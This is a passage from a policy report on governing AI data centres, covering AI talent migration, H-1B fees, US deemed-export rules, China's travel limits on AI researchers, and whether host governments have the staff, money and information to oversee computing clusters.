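| Washington, D.C. area | AI specialists are 13% of tech workers, against 26% in the Bay Area | Includes most of the Northern Virginia cluster |
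| Singapore | About 6,610 authors and inventors | Strict limits on new sites, so much of the demand went to Johor |
| UAE | About 3,090 authors and inventors | 5 GW planned, of which the builder has finished 200 MW |

The Washington percentages come from CBRE's *Which Markets Have the Most Tech Talent*. Washington is the main American exception, although Northern Virginia's data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing. Stanford HAI's data excludes China. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), a study of AI workforces by the European think tank interface, also leaves China out of most of its analysis, because few Chinese professionals use the websites that supply its data. Neither source can therefore show how well talent and computing match in the country with the second-largest share of AI chips.

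A large data centre brings many construction workers and few permanent staff. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, Oracle (2025) reported more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day and promised nearly 1,700 permanent jobs. That promise included a nearby expansion, which OpenAI later dropped, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* reports about 300 permanent jobs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion, which would be $104 million for each of those 300 jobs.

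Other data centers are also expected to employ far more people during construction than afterwards. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction in El Paso, Texas, and more than 300 employees afterwards. Amazon promises 2,250 construction jobs and 750 permanent ones in Louisiana. Most permanent staff look after networks, maintenance and security, so they could show an inspector around the building, but few would know what model a tenant is training.

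### Work visas and fees

In the United States, many skilled foreigners work on H-1B visas, which employers have to apply for. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). These visas cover every skilled profession, not just AI.

President Trump raised the fee for new H-1B visas to $100,000 in September 2025. He wanted to protect American workers from losing jobs to lower-paid foreigners, according to BNN Bloomberg's *What to know about Trump's US$100,000 H-1B visa fee* (2026). Twenty states sued, and a federal judge voided the fee in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). In July, an appeals court refused to restore it. Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026) reports that Trump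 extended the order imposing the fee in September 2026, while the court fight continued. Employers can't be sure what hiring someone from abroad will cost next year.

Even if the fee survives, it will do little to limit hiring by the companies that use the largest clusters. Hiring 1,000 foreign researchers would cost $100 million in fees, about 0.3% of the cost of the Abilene cluster. A university laboratory or a small company would find $100,000 per person much harder to pay. The fee also does little for oversight, because it doesn't depend on what someone will work on.

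### Schemes to attract researchers

The UAE's golden visa gives scientists, engineers and other skilled people renewable residence for up to ten years without an employer as sponsor. A foreigner on an ordinary Emirati work permit who loses a job normally has to find another or leave. The golden visa attracts people partly because it doesn't tie their residence to a job, but this also reduces the government's control over them.

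Stanford HAI's monthly averages for 2025 imply that the UAE gained only about 31 authors and inventors on net over the year, compared with about 312 for the United States. Relative to existing talent in each country, the UAE gained about seven times as fast. The data may miss engineers who build systems but don't publish, and they can't separate the effect of the visa from that of high pay and low taxes.

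Pal and colleagues find that people who took their first degree in India made up 33.4% of the UAE's AI workforce in 2025, up from 28.2% a year earlier. Other governments are also trying to attract these workers. The EU and India concluded a trade agreement in January 2026 with a companion framework on migration, which will give Indian professionals legal routes into 17 service sectors, including IT and research. Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland offer newcomers tax breaks or language training.

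### Vetting and deemed exports

Some governments check researchers before they get access to sensitive work. Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign students and researchers need a certificate before they can work on technology with possible military uses. Officials can check an applicant's past employers and funding, but they can't know how the applicant will later use the knowledge.

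American export law still applies after a foreign researcher arrives in the country. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

Suppose a company near San Francisco makes machines for chip factories. It hires a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa and wants her to improve a machine whose unpublished designs are under national security controls.

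1. The company checks whether the rules control the designs. Published information is exempt, and so is most basic research that scientists intend to publish.
2. It checks the engineer's status. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents or refugees, but it does apply to someone on a work visa.
3. It identifies the country. The rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so sharing the designs with her counts as an export to China. If she had since become a Canadian citizen, it would count as an export to Canada.
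4. It applies to BIS, the US export control agency, for a licence, because sending these designs to China would need one.
5. Until BIS decides, the company keeps her away from the designs. Showing her a drawing or explaining it over lunch could break the law.

When a US employer needs an export licence to share controlled technology with a foreign worker, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may attach conditions to it, such as a limit on which projects the worker can join. The visa system helps with enforcement, because an employer applying for an H-1B visa for a worker has to state whether such a licence is needed.

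The rule covers knowledge of how to make controlled items much more fully than it covers using them. The same engineer could run a training job on thousands of Nvidia chips in Texas, because using a chip doesn't normally reveal how to build one. She could probably also learn most of an AI developer's training methods, since the American control lists mainly cover chips and chipmaking equipment.

American export controls also apply to technology shared abroad. If an Emirati company shows controlled American designs to an Indian employee, this may count as a re-export to India. This matters in the UAE, where a third of the AI workforce trained in India.

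### China's limits on travel

China has gone further by restricting when some of its own citizens can leave. The evidence comes from published regulations and from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

China's travel regulations took effect on 15 September 2026. They allow exit bans on citizens whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, adds that the regulations cover people who break technology export rules, and that analysts are worried by how broad the regulations are. The commerce ministry is among the agencies that can act. Kyodo, relayed by the Thai site RYT9, reports that the regulations target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese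 citizens who work for foreign companies, but that it isn't clear how officials will enforce them.

The reports about AI researchers are more specific and harder to check. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that officials had begun telling AI specialists about wider travel limits, which cover well-known start-up founders and executives of strategically important companies. The spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives also need Beijing's approval, even for short trips. Bloomberg had earlier reported limits on leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of 2026. Its sources expected the limits to widen further.

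Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a Slovenian report, describes the same limits and notes that China has restricted some leading researchers for years. It came out two days after Bloomberg's story and may simply repeat it, so it's weak confirmation.

Nobody has publicly established how many people need approval to travel, how often officials refuse it, or what happens to those who travel without it. The effect of the requirement depends heavily on how often officials refuse, since people who need permission may still be able to leave. It is also unclear whether officials rely on the September regulations, because the reported limits on AI staff began months earlier.

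Bloomberg links the tightening to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal. Reversing a sale doesn't take back the knowledge that engineers have already shared with their new colleagues.

### Why people are harder to control than chips

| | Chips | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Serial numbers and sales records | No agreed definition of an AI worker |
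| Moving | Difficult once installed | A resignation and a plane ticket |
| Government's strongest power | Seize them or cut the power | Refuse a visa or, in some countries, prevent departure |
| Main legal limits | Property and contract law | Human rights and employment law |
| When they leave | The site loses the computing | Colleagues keep much of the knowledge, and a rival gains it too |

Estimates of American AI talent vary widely, but all three below may be right because they count different people. Stanford HAI found 220,520 authors and inventors. Boston Consulting Group's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go* (2025) put the country's AI workforce at 488,000, and CBRE counts 751,000 AI-related workers in the United States and Canada.

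The legal limits are also stricter for people. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. A government may restrict this right by law for reasons such as national security, but only as far as necessary. The United Nations committee that interprets the treaty has said that knowing state secrets alone doesn't justify stopping someone from leaving. A general restriction on AI researchers leaving the country would be hard to defend by that standard. However, China has signed the treaty without ratifying it, and Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE haven't joined.

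A government has some influence over AI companies whose researchers work in its region. California hosts few of the largest clusters, but its safety law, SB 53, applies to developers that may have trained their models in Texas or Ohio.

### Do restrictions keep knowledge in?

The best evidence that restrictions drive people away comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% afterwards, according to research that Pal and colleagues cite. The programme was meant to keep American technology from China, but it seems to have led some of the people who understood that technology to move there. Some of those who left might have done so anyway, since Beijing was offering generous funding and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere.

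The recent fall in migration to the United States is harder to blame on policy. Stanford HAI's measure of net arrivals peaked at about 325 authors and inventors a month in 2022 and fell to 26 in 2025. The $100,000 fee can't explain most of the drop, because it came only in the last months of that period. BCG finds that the decline began before the recent policy changes, and attributes it to slower hiring and less movement of talent worldwide. In its data up to August 2025, international moves by highly skilled people of all kinds had fallen 8.5% in a year.

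BCG expects US immigration policy to have little near-term effect on the overall AI workforce, but sees a greater risk for the small group of top researchers who come to US universities. Pal and colleagues report that foreigners make up 67% of the top AI researchers at US institutions. Losing a few hundred of them could matter a great deal, even though the total workforce would barely shrink.

It is too early to judge China's travel limits. Pal and colleagues found that the share of Chinese-trained people in the American AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between 2024 and 2025, and in Singapore's from 15.3% to 10.8%. Their data end in September 2025, before the reported limits on private companies began, so those limits can't have caused the declines. The share can also fall without anyone going home. If the American AI workforce grew by 38% over the period, the number of Chinese-trained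 people in it stayed the same.

The travel limits could also backfire. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious Chinese researchers may have to choose between staying at home and leaving early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. If some leave, China would keep its established experts but lose some of their successors. Travel rules also don't affect what companies publish, and Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of their models for anyone to download for free.

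## Do host governments have the staff, money and information to oversee clusters?

Visas, building permits, grid contracts and chip licences all depend on officials who have time to read the applications and know what to look for. Regulatory capacity is a government's practical ability to do this work. It has five main parts, and each needs its own measure.

| Part | Question | Possible measure |
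|---|---|---|
| Powers | What can officials order without a new law? | Whether they can enter a site, demand customer records and stop a job |
| Staff | Are there enough people with the right skills? | Sites or open cases per qualified official |
| Information | What do officials know before an investigation starts? | Share of running capacity whose users they can name |
| Money | Can the agency pay for the work every year? | Budget per site, and how many years it is secure for |
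| Independence | Can officials safely report bad news? | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the head of the agency |

Averaging the five parts would be misleading, because strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Malaysia's officials could seize servers but had few records of who was using them. An inspector in Abu Dhabi might have excellent records but still have to report a company chaired by the national security adviser.

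### How many people enforce the chip rules?

Some of the most detailed public figures are for BIS, the American export control agency. Its officers check American goods in host countries, although it isn't a host government's regulator, and it has to justify its staffing to Congress every year. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) gives the enforcement figures below, and *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the totals.

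| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency's budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and was asking for money, so he had a reason to describe his staff as overburdened, but the workload figures support him. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average enforcement agent's load at 26 cases and 19 leads. An agent who divided a 250-day working year equally among them could spend five or six days on each.

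Congress has been raising BIS's budget, but by less than the administration wants. BIS asked for $303 million for 2026 and got $235 million. For 2027, a bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, most of the request. BIS may also find it hard to spend a sudden increase well. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024.

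The November 2026 chip rule adds to the work, since many sales to five more countries now need a licence. Companies also need help to understand the rule. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. But according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. This could make it harder for a small Malaysian operator without a Washington lawyer to get help.

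### Sites per inspector

American officers abroad carry out end-use checks to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of them, or roughly 1,620. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) puts the number of these officers at 12 in June 2025, which works out to an average of about 135 checks each.

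The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven posts. The only one in South-east Asia, in Singapore, covers eight countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

One officer covers eight countries, including Malaysia, which has about 55 operating data centres. If the officer divided 135 checks equally among the eight countries, Malaysia would get 17, enough to visit fewer than a third of its data centres once a year. That would leave no time to check any other American goods in the country.

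This ratio is rough. The list of posts is undated and may be older than the increase to 25 officials, so Singapore may now have more than one official. The 1,840 checks cover all controlled goods, and checking a crate of aircraft parts is much quicker than checking a data centre. The ratio also leaves out Malaysia's own inspectors, but their total number is less useful because the government does not publish how many of them work on data centres.

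The number of sites is also a poor measure of the work involved, because sites vary in size. At ten minutes per rack of 72 chips, one person could check 10,000 chips in about three working days. A site the size of Stargate Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents, would take them more than five months, even if all its chips were Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwells.

### Grid regulators and local planners

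Comparable figures for utility regulators and planners are missing. They would have to be compiled from the separate budgets of 50 state commissions and thousands of counties and towns. Total headcounts wouldn't be enough, because the same staff also deal with household electricity bills or house extensions. A host needs to know how many engineers can check a large-load study and how many planners can assess a data centre application.

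Figures on staff workloads are easier to find. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had about four months to audit the 250 to 300 projects in its first batch, or about three per working day. An electrical engineer isn't trained to judge much of what the audit covers, such as a developer's finances.

Local offices receive fewer applications, but a single application can be larger than any their staff have handled before. Prince William County made a procedural mistake that voided the Digital Gateway's rezoning, despite its experience with data centres. A small county without a specialist lawyer is probably more likely to make such a mistake.

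The utilities that supply the sites may also be short of specialists. Most water systems serving major data centre clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with minimal IT staff, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The think tank cites the small utility that supplies electricity and water in Littleton, Massachusetts, where Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had access to the network for ten months.

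### Why officials may not know what they host

More staff won't help much if officials can't get the information they need or aren't allowed to share it. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before revealing their plans. Developers have some legitimate reasons for this, since a rival who learned of a project could bid for the same land.

In Pima County, Arizona, officials signed such an agreement over Project Blue, a data centre campus planned near Tucson. In June 2025 the county board approved the sale of land for it before the public knew the intended user. Local reporters later found the name, Amazon Web Services, in county records. An agreement like this may let a few officials learn a lot, but they can't discuss it with residents, neighbouring counties or an independent engineer who might notice a problem.

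Shell companies hide the user from officials. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediary companies in South-east Asia. The charges are unproven, but they show how little a host government might see, because each intermediary could look like an ordinary local buyer. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes how complex corporate structures make it hard to verify who ultimately owns a company in the region. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, warned Congress in a letter about shell companies operating where enforcement capacity is limited.

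Duplicate applications make it hard for a regulator to know how much of its workload comes from real projects. Specific cases are hard to document because applicants can often keep the details confidential. The closest example is the utility AEP Ohio, where requests fell by more than half once customers had to commit money, but the total doesn't show how many of the lost requests were duplicates.

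Responsibility for a data centre may also be divided among so many agencies that none of them has all the information it needs. The American government assigns a lead agency to each of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but data centres aren't one of those sectors. According to the American Security Project, this leaves no federal agency responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre. Owners generally don't have to report break-ins either. Divided responsibility may explain why Malaysia's ministers contradicted each other about the Speedmatrix investigation.

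New laws can divide oversight further. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* describes a Florida law, in force since July 2026, that bars public electric utilities from knowingly serving large sites that "foreign entities of concern" own or control. The law presumes that anyone with at least 25% of the votes or profits has control. A power company now has a reason to investigate foreign ownership, which is normally the job of national security officials. But it also has a reason not to investigate too closely, because the law only bars it from serving these sites knowingly.

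### A framework for comparing national regulation

In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare what governments have put in place to regulate AI. They cover China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and use the European Union as an additional comparison. They look at each government's laws, strategies, budgets and official guidance together, because a country's best-known AI law may contain little about who will enforce it.

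An evaluation would work like this:

1. The evaluators fix a cutoff date and list every official document they will consider.
2. They search these documents for evidence on 25 criteria, grouped into five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social effects.
3. Each evaluator independently scores the parts of every criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), citing the provision that supports the score.
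4. If the documents don't settle a question, the evaluators mark it "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.
5. They measure how far their scores agree, discuss the differences and calculate weighted averages.

One criterion is institutional capacity and authority, meaning whether the responsible body has a clear mandate, legal authority, staff, expertise, stable funding and independence, and whether it can coordinate with other agencies.

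The paper has no results on capacity. The researchers designed the method but haven't yet applied it in full to the eight jurisdictions. Their only worked example is for legal force, on which the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework would score 2. These scores don't show whether Singapore's officials are less able to oversee a company than South Korea's.

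Even a complete set of scores would be of limited use for overseeing clusters, because institutional capacity has little effect on the total. By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total, and capacity is one of six criteria in its category, so its weight is a thirtieth. A government that scored 1 instead of 5 on capacity would lose only 0.13 points overall. The researchers sensibly recommend reading the category scores before the total.

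The framework also leaves out state and local rules unless evaluators choose to include them, although American states and counties make most decisions about siting and power. Malaysia and the UAE aren't among the eight jurisdictions. Because the method relies on documents, evaluators would give credit for an inspectorate that is well funded on paper before anyone had checked whether it carries out inspections.

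### What AI institutes can offer

Several governments have set up institutes with technical staff that a county or trade ministry would struggle to hire. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and studies serious security risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work. India's 2025 guidelines propose an institute for that country too.

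These institutes could help a host interpret the information an operator gives it. If a company said that 10,000 chips were only answering customers' questions, specialists could check this claim against records of chip use and network traffic. They could also help officials write better questions, or test a model that a tenant had trained.

The British and American institutes have no authority to license, inspect or close a data centre. The EU's AI Office has more formal power because it helps enforce the AI Act, but that power covers developers of general-purpose models, not the data centres they use. A host government would still have to obtain the records under its own law before asking an institute to examine them.

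### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

| Remedy | What it could add | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees on developers | Money for staff | American energy regulators already recover their costs from industry | The agency may come to depend on new projects |
| Shared regional experts | Skills | Grid operators study connections for many utilities | Little experience with overseeing computing |
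| Outside auditors | Information | A pollution experiment in India | Companies often choose and pay their auditors |
| Joint inspection with the exporting country | Information and staff | BIS already makes over 1,800 checks a year | The exporter's priorities may come first |

Fees are probably the easiest remedy to adopt. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already recovers its operating costs from the companies it regulates. Ten inspectors at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of a 100 MW site, a one-year delay costs the developer $543 million, or about $1.5 million a day. A developer would gain from paying for all ten inspectors for a year if this let it open two days sooner.

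The law has to direct the money to the right work. Texas's fee for a first connection study helps pay for the engineering but not for identifying tenants. An annual charge on sites in operation would be better than a fee on applications, because the agency would have no financial reason to approve more projects.

Fines are a less reliable source of money. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) supports this with figures for fiscal 2025, when enforcement cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But $95 million of that came from a single penalty against the software company Cadence, and an agency can't count on a penalty that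 large every year to pay salaries.

Sharing experts makes sense where each government has too little work for a full-time specialist. If ten counties each receive one large application a year, they could share an engineer and a lawyer. Regional grid operators already provide a similar service for utilities. Much less evidence supports sharing experts on who uses the chips. Counties competing for the same project may also not want to share what they know.

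Outside auditors work best when the companies they audit don't control them. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A data centre is very different from a factory, but its auditors would face the same temptation to please the client.

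The newest American commitment differs from that model. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work without them. The commitment is voluntary, and it doesn't include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI computing. It also concerns the companies' own controls and gives host governments no right to see the auditors' findings.

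Joint inspection would combine the host's right to enter a site with the exporter's sales and licence records. BIS's end-use checks show that American officers can work in many countries, although all but 54 of the 1,840 checks in 2025 took place after the goods had shipped. A letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025) proposed a broader partnership with Malaysia, in which the United States would share information and help Malaysian officials screen foreign investors and find the real owners of new data centre companies. Chips with built-in protection against diversion could get through customs faster.

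Washington would have to help hosts in return. Singapore has complained that it received little of the evidence it requested from Washington, and a host has less reason to give a partner access to its data centres if that partner won't share its own records. American officers would also mostly look for breaches of American law, so the host would still need its own staff to check electricity use, local pollution and customers that only the host considers dangerous.

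### Is the real problem political will?

Critics can argue that governments blame a lack of staff when they don't want to enforce the rules. BIS's record partly supports this. The penalties it imposed rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, before its enforcement budget grew to $122 million. New leaders may have increased penalties by changing the agency's priorities. But large cases can take years, so earlier investigators probably did some of the work on the cases that led to the 2025 penalties.

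Licensing provides stronger evidence. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, in an average of 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In 2025 it processed about 30,500, in an average of 62 days. A shortage of staff can't easily explain why fewer applications took longer. A 43-day government shutdown contributed, but the new administration had also told licensing officers to suspend their work for months in early 2025. In her office's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of the House committee that oversees export controls, blames her political opponents' "baseless distrust" of career staff.

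Leaders can also announce a rule without providing for its enforcement. In mid-2026, BIS confirmed that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tough policy on China, noted that the guidance included no new enforcement measures, such as requiring chip producers to check that their orders weren't going to these subsidiaries.

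Whether a shortage of inspectors excuses a missing measure depends on what the measure would cost. Malaysia could keep a register of imported chips, and the UAE could publish a count of audits, with few new staff, so a shortage is a poor excuse for not doing so. It is a much better excuse for failing to trace the owners of several hundred tenants or to work out from network records what a customer is training.

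That kind of work takes more than political will. Singapore opened its own investigation into Megaspeed but still lacked evidence from abroad. A determined minister can issue an order in a day, but hiring people who understand both corporate ownership and AI servers takes much longer. Governments that say they lack capacity would be more convincing if they had already adopted the cheap measures.
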